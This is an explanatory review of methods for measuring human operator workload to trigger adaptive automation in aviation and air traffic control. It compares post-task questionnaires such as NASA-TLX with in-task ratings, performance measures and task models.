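# Measuring operator workload for adaptive automation: questionnaires after the task compared with real-time performance, physiological and eye measures

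## What is operator workload, and what must an adaptive system know about it?

Operator workload, or mental workload, is the mental capacity and effort that a job requires of the person doing it, such as flying an aircraft, directing air traffic or running a power plant. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, measure workload because a person's capacity is limited, and exceeding it can lead to mistakes. In adaptive automation, the system changes its own level or scope of automation during the task, taking over some of the work when the operator has too much and handing it back when things are quieter. The system therefore needs to measure workload while there is still time to act on it. Researchers developed many of the established methods for a different purpose, comparing two displays or procedures after a trial was over.

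### Taskload, workload and performance

An air traffic controller might have six aircraft in the sector and, ten minutes later, twelve. The taskload, meaning the demands that the task places on the operator, has doubled, and anyone could measure it by counting the aircraft without looking at the controller. Workload is how hard this particular controller has to work to meet those demands. It may have risen only a little if the new arrivals are following one another down the same route, or a great deal if several are on crossing courses and the controller is at the end of a night shift. Performance is how well the controller does the job, meaning whether the aircraft stay safely apart and how quickly pilots get an answer, and it may not have changed at all.

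In *Workload Assessment Methodology*, a much-used handbook chapter, O'Donnell and Eggemeier define workload as the portion of the operator's limited capacity that a task actually requires. De Greef and Arciszewski point out in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* that training raises this capacity over the long run and fatigue lowers it, so workload can rise while the taskload stays constant. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) drew on more than 500 publications for *Human Mental Workload* and found no universally accepted definition. They sort the measures into three classes (self-report, task performance and physiological indices) and note that researchers seldom use all three together.

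Performance cannot simply stand in for workload, as a curve drawn by O'Donnell and Eggemeier illustrates. In region A, where workload is low to moderate, the operator has spare capacity and meets a heavier load by working harder, so performance stays level. In region B, the operator can no longer compensate, and performance falls as workload rises. In region C, performance is so poor and variable that it hardly distinguishes one level of load from another. The curve is hypothetical and combines several earlier proposals. In its terms, a controller handling twelve aircraft with a clean record may be well inside region A or one aircraft from its edge, and one cannot tell which from the record alone.

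### From fixed allocation to a loop

Designers traditionally decided once, during design, which functions to give to people and which to machines. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, traces the move from "who does what" to "who does what and when". The change began in 1974 with a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The investigators kept finding situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting actions. If either could do a task acceptably, there was no need to assign it permanently to one of them. The engineer William Rouse set out an early version of the idea in *Adaptive Allocation of Decision Making Responsibility between Supervisor and Computer* (1976), and later used the name "adaptive aiding" for help given only when human performance requires it. By Rouse's account, pilots who heard the proposal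 in 1974 and 1975 responded with anything from thoughtful caution to ridicule.

Adaptive automation was partly a response to dissatisfaction with automation that stays on. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, describe an experiment in which people who only watched a tracking system were slower to notice a sudden change in its behaviour than people who were steering it. A similar experiment with a sorting task found the opposite, so the effect may be confined to tracking. Still, the worry that operators lose touch with a process they only monitor explains why an adaptive system has to give work back when workload is too low, as well as take it away when workload is too high.

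De Greef and Arciszewski explain adaptive automation with an analogy from control engineering. An aircraft grows lighter as it burns fuel, so a good engine controller adjusts its own settings during the flight. Similarly, an adaptive system adjusts the division of tasks as the operator's cognition changes. It monitors some signal, estimates workload from it, and moves work between person and machine. In their naval command system, the unit of work is the "track", the on-screen record of a ship or aircraft, and the machine relieves the crew by taking over more tracks. The system forms a closed loop because the new division of work alters the operator's state, which alters the next reading.

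The analogy is weakest on measurement, because an engineer can calculate how much fuel has been used but cannot measure workload directly. Operators also regulate their own workload while the system is adjusting it. Parasuraman and colleagues cite a model by Hancock and Chignell in which people plan ahead, reschedule and postpone parts of a task to keep the demands tolerable. A falling reading may therefore mean that the work has become easier or that the operator has postponed some of it.

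### Who has the authority to switch

In adaptable automation, only the operator changes the level of automation. Bernabei and Costantino (2024), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review of 181 documents, classify the field by who has the authority to reallocate work: nobody in static automation, the operator in adaptable automation, the machine in adaptive automation, and either one in hybrid schemes, where authority can pass between them. They also use "adaptive automation" for every non-static kind, as other authors do, so the term alone does not show whether the operator or the machine controls the changes.

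Not every transfer of a task between automation and a human operator is adaptive. Inagaki describes a crew who have prepared for an automatic landing when strong winds force them to switch to a runway that isn't equipped for one. They disengage the autopilot and fly by hand, over mountains and short of time. No workload or performance criterion prompted this transfer, and it made the pilots' job harder.

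Rouse argues that the machine should decide when to help because operators most need help when they have the least attention left to request it. An operator with enough capacity to instruct and supervise an aid could probably manage without one. The usual reply is that the computer can fail too, and an operator who must watch for wrong switches has an extra task. Many designers also hold, on principle, that final authority belongs to the human. The experiments that Inagaki collects do not settle the dispute. Participants in one managed their resources more efficiently when they invoked the automation themselves, while tired participants in another tended not to engage it even when they were supposed to. An adaptable system can leave the operator to judge workload, but an adaptive system that responds to workload must estimate it.

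### The families of trigger

A trigger is the signal and rule that make an adaptive system switch automation on or off. De Greef and Arciszewski, following earlier authors, group triggers into five types.

| Family | What sets off the switch | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical events | A predefined event in the mission or surroundings | A hostile missile comes within a set range and the crew has not engaged it | Takes no account of how loaded this operator is |
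| Performance | A decline in how well the operator does the task | Responses become slower | The decline may come after help was needed |
| Physiology | A change in heart, brain, skin or eye signals | The pupil widens | Signals can lag, and extra effort can look like overload |
| Models | A prediction from the task or from the operator's actions | Software adds up the mental demands of concurrent tasks | Only as good as the theory behind it |
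| Hybrids | Two or more of these together | A naval system combines performance with a model of task load | More to build and tune |

Other authors count the methods differently but largely agree. Parasuraman and colleagues describe four and discuss combinations of them separately, while Inagaki has three because he groups performance and physiology under measurement. The list is also still open. In *Adapting to the human*, Hauptman, Flathmann and McNeese (2024) extracted triggers from 60 articles and proposed a definition of adaptive autonomy, three decades after the Parasuraman report.

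Critical events are the baseline for the other families because they require no measurement of the operator. Parasuraman and colleagues describe the US Navy's Aegis combat system, which runs on a small set of rules that the ship's commander chooses in advance. In one mode, an enemy aircraft at a specified range causes the system to prepare a missile, but the operator still has to press the fire button. In a faster mode, the defences act without the operator. Such rules are easy to understand and test, but they rest on the assumption that the event overloads whoever is on duty, which is true of only some operators. The other families are meant to improve on this, and the improvement has to justify the added measurement.

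### Online and offline

The words "online" and "offline" refer to both when data are collected and when the result is computed. For an online measure, both happen during the task and soon enough to act on the result. Otherwise, the measure is offline. For example, EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, runs continuously while a person works, but it is an offline measure if a researcher analyses it a week later. That researcher can use the whole recording, including what came after the moment being assessed, whereas an adaptive system working during the task has only the data recorded so far.

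Operators can also report their workload during a task. The task battery that Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) describe in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* sounds a tone at a set interval, for instance every 30 seconds, and gives the operator ten seconds to rate current workload from 1 to 10. They added this rating, a solution they call "admittedly imperfect", because earlier versions had to pause the simulation for the NASA-TLX, a six-item workload questionnaire, and a pause is impossible in real flight.

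Older papers use the terms slightly differently. When Parasuraman and colleagues call modelling an "off-line" technique, they mean that engineers can prepare the model before the mission. Its output may still be available from moment to moment during the flight.

### What makes a workload measure good

O'Donnell and Eggemeier list five criteria for choosing a workload measure. Sensitivity is how well the measure detects changes in workload. Diagnosticity is how well it shows which of the operator's resources is under load, such as perception or the control of movement. Intrusion is how much taking the measurement degrades the main task. Implementation requirements include instruments, software and operator training. Operator acceptance is operators' willingness to follow the instructions and use the technique as intended.

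These criteria conflict. Measuring performance on the main task is easy to accept and does not interfere with the work, but it is insensitive throughout region A. A secondary task is an extra job, such as answering radio calls, whose results show how much capacity the main task leaves over. It is sensitive in region A and often diagnostic, but it is also the technique most likely to interfere with the main task. Interference harms performance, and the measure then no longer reflects the load of doing the task properly. O'Donnell and Eggemeier give intrusion and implementation more weight than acceptance, but concede that there were no data for ranking the sensitive techniques against each other.

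Diagnosticity becomes more important when a workload measure controls automation, because the adaptive system has to choose which task to take over. In a design study, a global reading is a reasonable first screen, and the investigator can look for the source of the problem later. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of a pilot heavily loaded with visual information who could still cope well with spoken messages. A measure that shows only that workload is high may trigger a change this pilot does not need.

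### What control demands in addition

The five criteria were meant for evaluating equipment and tasks, and a measure can satisfy all of them and still be useless as a trigger for adaptive automation. Control requires continuous measurement, which is difficult with behavioural measures because a person supervising an automated process may think hard for minutes and press almost nothing. Heart, brain and eye signals remain available during these periods, which is the main reason to accept their cost. Control also requires a short delay, because a correct estimate of an overload that has already passed may trigger help at the wrong time. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore wanted assessments from second to second or minute to minute, depending on the mission.

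The hardest requirement to meet is validity for one person at one moment. Most validation studies have a group do an easy and a hard version of a task, then check whether the measure's mean differs between them. Suppose an index averages 3 points higher in the hard version, and single readings scatter around each mean with a standard deviation of 6 points. A cut-off halfway between the two means would misclassify about 40 per cent of single readings. The average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so the same cut-off would misclassify it less than 1 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real measures, and it explains how one with an excellent published record can be a poor basis for switching automation on or off.

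Operators also differ from one another, and taking more readings does not remove those differences. Under the same taskload, a superior pilot may have capacity left while an average one is at the limit. Inagaki concludes that an algorithm built for the "average" operator will suit neither the person with spare capacity nor the one already at a peak. Physiological readings are also hard to interpret on their own. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that a reaction time of 200 milliseconds is fast by any standard, but an amplitude of 15 microvolts in the P300, a brain response to a noticed event, cannot be interpreted without the details of the recording. They propose making a profile of each pilot beforehand that links known states to measured signals. This is done by calibration, which means recording a person under known easy and hard conditions to set the weights and threshold of that person's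 estimate. Bernabei and Costantino likewise find that critical thresholds vary too much between people to be fixed in advance, and partly for that reason they judge triggers based on external events more practicable for factories.

### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Testing any of this requires a task whose difficulty an experimenter can set. A common choice is the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, or MATB, a computer task that Comstock and Arnegard introduced in *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research* (1992) for NASA, the US space agency. It imitates activities of an aircraft crew closely enough to be recognisable and simply enough for people who are not pilots. The participant does four things at once:

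- Tracking: hold a drifting target at the centre of a grid with a joystick.
- System monitoring: watch a set of lights, and in some versions moving scales, and respond when one leaves its normal state.
- Communication: listen to radio messages and retune a radio when the message is for one's own call sign.
- Fuel management: switch pumps on and off to hold two draining tanks at a target level, while pumps occasionally fail.

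The experimenter raises the taskload by making the target drift faster, the messages more frequent or the pumps less reliable. The software can also take over some subtasks, which vary by version. It usually takes over tracking, because tracking requires continuous attention and is easy to hand back and forth between the operator and the software.

The battery logs performance on each subtask separately, but not always in a form that could be used to trigger automation. In the sample configuration in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software* (Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues, 2011), the program writes a summary of tracking error to a file every 15 seconds and the fuel levels every 30. These intervals are short enough for analysis after the session but long for a controller that has to respond within seconds. A version from Tennessee State University makes subtask scores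 available while the simulation runs. Vogl and colleagues built the Army battery on that version, and it can use performance to start and end the automation.

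## Why can a questionnaire filled in after the task not drive the automation?

Researchers who use the MATB most often measure workload with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, derived it from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. It has since become a benchmark for other workload measures. The main obstacle to using it to control adaptive automation is that people give the ratings after the work is over, but there are also difficulties in interpreting the score.

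### From six ratings to one score

After the task, the operator marks six scales, each scored from 0 to 100. Five run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high score there means the operator felt unsuccessful.

The operator also compares the six scales in pairs, 15 in all, and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it, from 0 to 5. According to NASA's manual for the computer version, the experimenter calculates the overall score by multiplying each rating by its weight, adding up the products and dividing by 15.

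Suppose an air traffic controller gives these answers after a busy session:

| Scale | What the operator rates | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | Success in reaching the task's goals | 40 | 2 | 80 |
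| Effort | How hard it was to perform at that level | 75 | 3 | 225 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress and discouragement | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The products add up to 1,035, which gives a score of 69. The plain average of the six ratings is 54. The weighted score is higher because this controller gave high ratings to the most heavily weighted scales, while the low rating for physical demand has no weight.

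Hart and Staveland introduced the weights because people mean different things by "workload", such as time pressure or effort. Their earlier nine-scale questionnaire weighted the scales by each person's general idea of workload. It reduced the differences between raters but was not substantially more sensitive than a single overall rating, so they tied the weights to the specific task instead. The method is still rather coarse, because no scale can count for more than a third of the total, and anyone who chooses consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, however much or little the scales differ in importance.

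Many researchers skip the weights and average the ratings, a version known as the raw TLX. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines* (2026), a study of infusion pumps with critical care nurses, describes this version as now much more common than the original. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which had compared the two versions. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded that "you can take your pick".

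*Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) defends the full procedure because the weights show where each person's workload came from. In the paper's online experiment, the seven people who completed the full version averaged 65 with weighting and 52 without, from the same ratings. Seven people are too few to show how large the gap usually is. But an adaptive system set to step in at 60 would have helped this group if it used the weighted score and not if it used the raw one.

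### Late, remembered and averaged

*NASA Task Load Index (NASA TLX)*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, describes the questionnaire as an offline measure that controllers usually complete at the end of a 60- to 90-minute simulation exercise. If a controller was overloaded in the twentieth minute, the score arrives at least 40 minutes later, too late to help. The 2023 review *Stress and Workload Assessment in Aviation* calls the lack of a real-time index the questionnaire's major limitation, since researchers cannot immediately evaluate the effect of a single brief event.

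Using the questionnaire more often would not solve this, because real air traffic does not pause long enough for the operator to fill it in. Hart and Staveland report that the six ratings took less than a minute and the weights no more than two minutes. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo measured a median of 81 seconds for the raw version and 156 seconds for the full version.

The ratings also depend on memory. Hart and Staveland acknowledge that the experience of each moment gives way to the next, and that people seldom put a number on such impressions or try to remember them. Afterwards, people can rate only what they happened to retain. However, NASA's manual reports that in a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation, ratings people gave during the task correlated highly with ratings they gave later while watching a visual re-creation of it. A researcher can therefore use a replay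 to get a fairly detailed record without interrupting anyone, but these ratings still come too late to control the automation during the task.

Even if operators remembered the task perfectly, a single score would have to cover the whole period. Suppose an operator's workload stays at 30 for ten minutes and then at 90 for five. If the operator averaged exactly over time, the score would be 50, the same as for someone whose workload stayed at 50 throughout. Yet the first operator may have needed help for five minutes and the second not at all. Real operators probably do not average so evenly, because peaks and surprises can influence their ratings disproportionately. That might push the first operator's score up towards 90, but the score still would not show when the peak came or how long it lasted.

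Some questionnaires partly address this problem. *A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload* (Vogl, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) describes the Crew Status Survey, in which aircrew rate both their highest and their average workload on a seven-point scale. Those two ratings would distinguish the operators in the example, but would not show when the peak occurred.

### Ratings during the task

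The Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) is a compromise between a questionnaire and a continuous measure. A British air traffic control evaluation unit developed it for simulations. According to SKYbrary's *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*, a light flashes at the controller's position, usually every two minutes, and the controller presses one of five buttons. Button 1 means the controller has nothing to do, and button 5 means the controller is behind on tasks and losing track of the full picture. If the controller doesn't answer, the light goes out after 20 seconds. The rating is available immediately, which makes ISA an online measure, but answering takes some attention away from the work.

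Tattersall and Foord (1996), in *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload*, tested how much this matters. Participants used a joystick to follow a moving square, and the experimenters made the task harder by speeding up the square. The instantaneous self-assessment (ISA) ratings correlated with ratings given after the task, with tracking error and with heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats. But participants tracked less accurately when they had to give ISA ratings. This happened whether they answered aloud or pressed a button, so needing their hands for both tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

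Other experiments found less disturbance. In a 1995 air traffic control simulation for Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, David and Pledger found a small loss of performance when controllers answered by keyboard and none when they spoke. Jordan had concluded in 1994 that ISA was not intrusive. The difference may lie in the tasks, because a moment's inattention in tracking immediately produces an error, while a controller can finish an urgent instruction before answering. How the experimenters measured the loss may also matter. If each answer may take up to 20 seconds and the light flashes every two minutes, the answering periods cover a sixth of the session, and a loss confined to them could be hard to see in a score for the whole exercise.

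The Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT) requires the operator to rate time load, mental effort and emotional stress each time, each at one of three levels. Beforehand, the operator ranks all 27 possible combinations, and a statistical procedure turns the ranking into a single workload scale. SKYbrary's *Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT)* reports that SWAT was more disruptive than ISA in the 1995 simulation. An earlier Eurocontrol trial used SWAT only at the end, but it still could not distinguish heavy from light strain. Hart and Staveland, who were proposing a rival method, object that three levels are too few because most tasks fall in the middle.

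The interval between prompts is also a compromise, because a long one may miss peaks in workload and a short one may interrupt the controller's thinking. Answering the 30-second prompts in the Army battery that Vogl and colleagues describe could take up to a third of the session. People can report much shorter peaks if asked about them. In *Detecting Short Periods of Elevated Workload* (Verwey and Veltman, 1996), twelve people drove an instrumented car while doing an extra visual or mental task for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, and their ratings detected even the ten-second periods. However, the experimenters knew when those periods were, and a prompt every two minutes would miss most peaks of that length. On Airbus prototypes in the 1980s, an observer on board prompted the pilots when their tasks changed significantly, or about every three minutes. Software that could recognise the right moments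 itself would already have much of the information the prompts were meant to collect.

The ratings are also least dependable when the operator is busiest. Controllers under heavy load put off answering and eventually ignore the light. An adaptive system could treat a missing answer as a sign of overload, but the controller may just not have noticed the light. Controllers who have just come through a busy spell may also rate a quiet moment too high, and the automation would then step in after the need for help had passed.

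If the rating controls the automation directly, operators can also use it to request help once they learn that pressing 5 brings it. The system is then close to adaptable automation, and Rouse's objection to relying on the operator's request applies again.

### Better for comparison than for a threshold

The questionnaire has advantages for comparing tasks or designs. It requires no sensors, costs almost nothing and exists in more than a dozen languages. When Hart and Staveland repeated a test after four weeks, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83. The individual scales can also show a designer whether the problem is time pressure or, for example, frustration, which helps in deciding which part of a job to automate.

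Ratings also capture experience that no sensor records. Hart notes that watching for rare events can impose a very high workload even though the person appears to be doing almost nothing. Hart and Staveland point out that people who consider their workload excessive may drop tasks or lower their standards even if the demands are objectively low, which nobody could predict from a count of aircraft.

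There is strong evidence that questionnaires detect large differences in taskload. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* (2024) reviewed 19 articles and found a mean NASA-TLX score of 25.3 for the easy version of the battery and 62.8 for the hard one. But scores ranged from 10 to 56 for the easy versions and from 45 to 77 for the hard ones, so a score of 50 could belong to an easy task in one laboratory and a hard task in another. Some of this variation reflects real differences in how the experimenters set up the battery, but people also rate a task relative to what they have just been doing and to the range of tasks they expect. In one of Hart and Staveland's studies, ratings also averaged 7 points higher on a computer than on paper, although the pattern across tasks was almost identical.

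None of this does much harm in an experiment that compares two designs under the same conditions. But a trigger for automation needs a fixed point at which workload is too high, often called a redline. Hart, who co-developed the NASA-TLX questionnaire, wrote in 2006 that researchers were still a long way from a redline that applies across different tasks.

### What the scales measure

Researchers also disagree about whether a score such as 69 measures workload at all. Ratings, physiological measures and measures of spare capacity for a secondary task often do not rise and fall together. They should if, as is usually assumed, a task produces a single underlying quantity, workload, that affects all three. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) start from this assumption in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*

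Overall questionnaire scores are also only weakly related to performance on the main task. Matthews and colleagues list ten performance measures from seven samples, each of between 101 and 342 people. They chose demanding tasks on which a shortage of mental capacity should harm performance. People with higher overall scores did significantly worse on only four of the ten measures. The single scale on which people rate their own performance was related to actual performance on seven, so people often have some idea of how well they did.

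Hart had already answered part of this criticism. Someone may perform well under an unacceptable workload, so designers need to know about both. This reply is convincing when people have spare capacity, as in region A of O'Donnell and Eggemeier's curve, but less so for the tasks that Matthews and colleagues selected. Critics have also complained that the six scales correlate with one another, but Hart takes this as a sign that they all measure some aspect of the same thing.

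Matthews and colleagues accept that better measurement would help. For example, researchers correct heart rate for each person's resting level but rarely correct ratings for how the same person would rate a trivial task. Matthews and colleagues still doubt that perfect instruments would make the measures agree, because a judgement about one's own state, a bodily response and a way of allocating effort are different things. They offer two interpretations of the rating scales.

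One view of workload, the operational one, comes from de Winter (2014), *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*. It defines workload as whatever the form and the scoring procedure produce, and holds that the number is worth having if it predicts something important, such as errors. Opponents reply that this confuses what is being measured with how it is measured, and one has called it an "ethical cop-out". The operational view could work for adaptive automation, but it would take a lot of work to apply. Without a theory to justify using one setting's threshold in another, designers would have to show in each setting that the score predicts trouble.

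The other interpretation is that the ratings measure something real, but it is a person's appraisal of the situation rather than the mental capacity in use. People judge their load against what they expect of the job and of themselves, so they can see a moderate workload as their duty and a high one as exploitation. In a driving simulator experiment that Matthews and colleagues cite, people drove considerably faster when the lanes were wider, yet reported less effort. If this interpretation is right, two controllers with the same spare capacity could give different ratings because one of them resents the shift, and a system that relied on the ratings would give that controller more help.

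More recently, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, reviewed papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They found widespread problems in how researchers administered NASA-TLX and analysed and reported the results, and little consistency in what researchers took it to measure. They then tested NASA-TLX and a newer scale, the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, on a typical computer task. Neither was very sensitive or agreed well with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity).

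The MATB studies found large differences between easy and hard conditions that the experimenters had deliberately set far apart, whereas two versions of a computer interface may differ only slightly. An adaptive system would have to detect slight differences too, because it should step in before the operator reaches the hard condition. Researchers still use the questionnaire to develop such systems. Its scores serve as ground-truth labels, the workload values that a model learns to reproduce from other signals.

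## Can the operator's performance, or a model of the task, be the trigger?

The computer that runs a task usually has information about how well the operator is doing and which tasks are under way, which a questionnaire cannot supply in time. Either could trigger automation without sensors on the operator's body. Performance reflects the individual operator, but it may not change until that person is already overloaded. A model of the task can predict workload in advance, but its predictions are the same for every operator.

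### Primary and secondary tasks

A primary-task measure shows how well the operator is doing the job itself. Eggemeier, in *Workload Metrics for System Evaluation*, gives the example of how far a pilot strays from the glideslope, the correct path of descent, on final approach. In the MATB, the primary-task measures include tracking error, response time to warning lights and the proportion of signals the operator misses. A computer can calculate tracking error many times a second, but it can record a response time only when an event requires a response.

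A secondary-task measure scores the operator's performance on an extra job. If an operator catches 90 per cent of the deviations on a gauge when doing nothing else, but 60 per cent while also controlling traffic, the drop indicates how much capacity the traffic is using. This inference holds only if the operator puts the traffic first and gives the gauge whatever capacity is left, and if the two tasks compete for the same capacity. Eggemeier notes that some secondary tasks respond differently to load on perception and thinking than to load on movement, so the gauge task might reflect the load from a crowded display but not from a difficult manoeuvre.

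### A gauge that controls the automation

Kaber and Riley (1999) used performance on a secondary task as the trigger. In the main task, students had to eliminate coloured squares moving towards the centre of a radar-like display before the squares arrived or collided. In the secondary task, they watched a gauge on another screen and pressed a key when its pointer left the acceptable zone. The computer compared each person's detection rate on the gauge with their own rate in training. If the rate fell by more than 20 per cent, the computer beeped three times and displayed a message calling for automation of the main task. When the rate recovered, it displayed another message calling for manual control. One group had to obey the messages, and the other could treat them as suggestions. Kaber and Riley derived the 20 per cent limit from the scores of four of their ten participants, which left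 six for the experiment.

Both groups eliminated a larger share of the targets with automation than by hand. During manual control, the group that had to obey did better than the group that could choose. Kaber and Riley attribute this to the attention needed to decide whether to accept each suggestion. The group that had to obey also had a lower measured workload while the automation was on. However, the messages appeared on the gauge screen, and Kaber and Riley suspect that people who had to follow them looked at that screen more. That alone would have helped them catch more deviations and so appear less loaded. The experiment shows that a secondary task can control the switching, but it had no group working without adaptive automation, so it can't show whether the switching helped.

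*Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) tested the method on 40 students in a simplified air traffic task, this time with a fully manual group for comparison. The researchers set each person's limits from their scores while practising both tasks together. The automation came on when the gauge score fell one standard deviation below that person's mean and went off when it rose one standard deviation above. It could switch only at the end of a full minute. The results favoured adaptive automation over fully manual control. People adapted to it better when it took over gathering information or carrying out actions than when it took over analysis or decisions.

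Individual limits did not remove the uncertainty in the scores. If a person's minute-by-minute scores were normally distributed around a constant mean, about one score in six would fall below the lower limit by chance. Yet one participant never triggered the automation in two 20-minute trials. Kaber and colleagues also told participants to divide their attention equally between the tasks, so the gauge score depended on how each person followed that instruction as well as on how much capacity the traffic left them.

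### Using performance to hand work back

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used performance to decide when people should take over a task from automation. In three 30-minute sessions of simulated flight, participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while automation monitored the engine instruments. The automation sometimes missed a malfunction, which participants had to catch. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, regardless of their performance. The researchers called this "model-based" because it relied on a general expectation that monitoring would be poor by then. Participants in a second group took over only if their own detection rate so far was below a set criterion. The control group left the engine task to the automation throughout.

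*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from a US Navy project, includes figures for what appears to be the same experiment, with 18 participants who were not pilots. In the first 40 minutes, all three groups detected about 35 per cent of the automation's failures. After the ten minutes of manual work, the two adaptive groups detected about 62 per cent. The advantage shrank over the following blocks, but a further experiment found that a second manual period could help sustain it. Experienced pilots also improved after a manual period, though the researchers tested them only with the fixed schedule.

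The two adaptive groups benefited about equally, but the experiment was probably a weak test of whether measuring each person's performance is worthwhile. The average detection rate was about 35 per cent and the criterion was 57, so most people in the performance-based group probably had to do the manual block anyway. That would mean the two groups received nearly the same treatment.

This trigger would also be hard to use outside the laboratory. The experimenters could score detection because they had programmed the failures. If an aircraft's computer could recognise a malfunction that the automation had missed, it could alert the pilot to it. A working version would probably have to insert artificial failures, which could distract the pilot from real ones.

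### When extra effort hides the load

De Waard's region model, from a 1996 dissertation on drivers' workload, adds detail to region A of O'Donnell and Eggemeier's curve, where performance stays level. In the middle of the region, the operator copes easily. Towards the upper end, performance stays as good only because the operator makes more effort. Towards the lower end, the task is monotonous and the operator has to make an effort to stay alert. Below that, performance falls because the operator is no longer engaged enough.

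The psychologist Robert Hockey's theory of compensatory control explains why performance can remain level as demand rises. People protect their most important goals but may, for example, become fatigued, neglect minor tasks or switch to a simpler strategy. Eggemeier cites studies in which secondary-task scores and workload ratings differed between levels of demand but primary-task performance did not. A trigger based only on primary-task performance would not detect this period of rising effort, when help could still prevent a decline.

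Performance scores can also mislead when people change strategy. In one of the Navy experiments that Morrison describes, participants did a tracking task and a classification task together. When the experimenters raised the frequencies that drove the tracking task, tracking did not change significantly and classification improved. The researchers thought that participants had changed how they tracked. Neither score would have triggered help from an adaptive system, even though the demands had increased.

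A fall in performance is ambiguous too, because it can occur at either end of the region model. A lower detection rate was a reason to automate in Kaber and Riley's experiment, but a reason to give the operator more to do in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. The researchers could choose the right response because they had designed the situation and knew what was likely to be wrong. An adaptive system with only the score might take work away from someone who is bored, or give more to someone who is overloaded. It would need other information, such as the current taskload, to tell these cases apart.

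### Too few events to score

As automation takes over more of a job, there is less operator performance to score, however hard the operator is thinking. A score based on only a few events is also unreliable. Suppose five malfunctions occur in ten minutes and the system hands a task back if the operator catches fewer than 57 per cent of them, so that the operator must catch at least three to pass. If detections are independent, an operator who catches 75 per cent in the long run would fail about one time in ten, and one who catches only 35 per cent would pass nearly a quarter of the time. Parasuraman and colleagues reduced this problem by using each person's performance over the first 40 minutes, but a controller whose workload doubles in ten minutes cannot wait that long.

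A secondary task could supply more frequent events, but it also adds work when the operator may already have too much. Eggemeier describes two ways to limit its interference with the primary task. Cross-adaptive methods make the secondary task easier whenever primary-task performance falls below a criterion. Researchers used them successfully with continuous tracking, but jobs made up of separate events may not provide a suitable score for adjusting the difficulty. The other method is an embedded secondary task, which uses a lower-priority part of the real job, such as radio communication. This avoids an artificial task, but it can be scored only when a message arrives, and a slow reply to an important message can cause trouble.

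### When performance is what matters

These objections concern performance as a measure of workload, but some systems may not need to measure workload. If the aim is to keep an aircraft close to the glideslope, its distance from the glideslope can trigger the aid directly. It may not matter whether the pilot strayed because of overload, boredom or a gust of wind, if the aid corrects the path. This also avoids having to find a workload threshold that means the same thing for everyone, because the limit applies to the aircraft's position.

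Performance works best as a trigger when the system can score it continuously and there is enough time between the first decline and any harm. For example, a designer might have the aid start when the operator's deviation reaches half the permitted limit. Tracking meets these conditions better than monitoring for rare failures, where the first recorded error may be the one that causes the accident.

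Deciding when to switch the aid off is harder, because once the automation is flying the approach, the pilot produces no tracking error from which to judge whether they are ready to take over again. In one experiment in Morrison's collection, the automation returned the tracking task after two minutes. Kaber and Riley avoided the problem by having participants watch the gauge in both modes, but this meant giving them an additional task.

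A performance trigger also does not activate automation for a pilot who is flying accurately but has no spare capacity. That may be acceptable if nothing else goes wrong, but Eggemeier points out that designers often want to keep some capacity in reserve for events such as an equipment failure.

### Adding up the demands of the task

A task model estimates workload from what the operator has to do, so it can give an estimate even when the operator is sitting still. *Survey of Methods to Predict Controller Workload for Real-Time Monitoring* (Roychoudhury, Spirkovska and colleagues, 2018) describes several models for air traffic control. The simplest, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was using at the time, counts the aircraft expected in a controller's sector. If the forecast exceeds the sector's limit in any minute, traffic managers reroute or delay flights.

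Another model, by Welch and colleagues, estimates how much of the controller's time the work will take. It multiplies the rate of each kind of task by its average duration, adds the results and includes a fixed 10 per cent for background activities. With invented numbers, an hour's work might look like this:

| Work | Times per hour | Seconds each | Share of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background activities | | | 10% |
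| Aircraft entering or leaving the sector | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Scanning the traffic | 200 | 6 | 33% |
| Resolving conflicts | 4 | 60 | 7% |
| Total | | | 83% |

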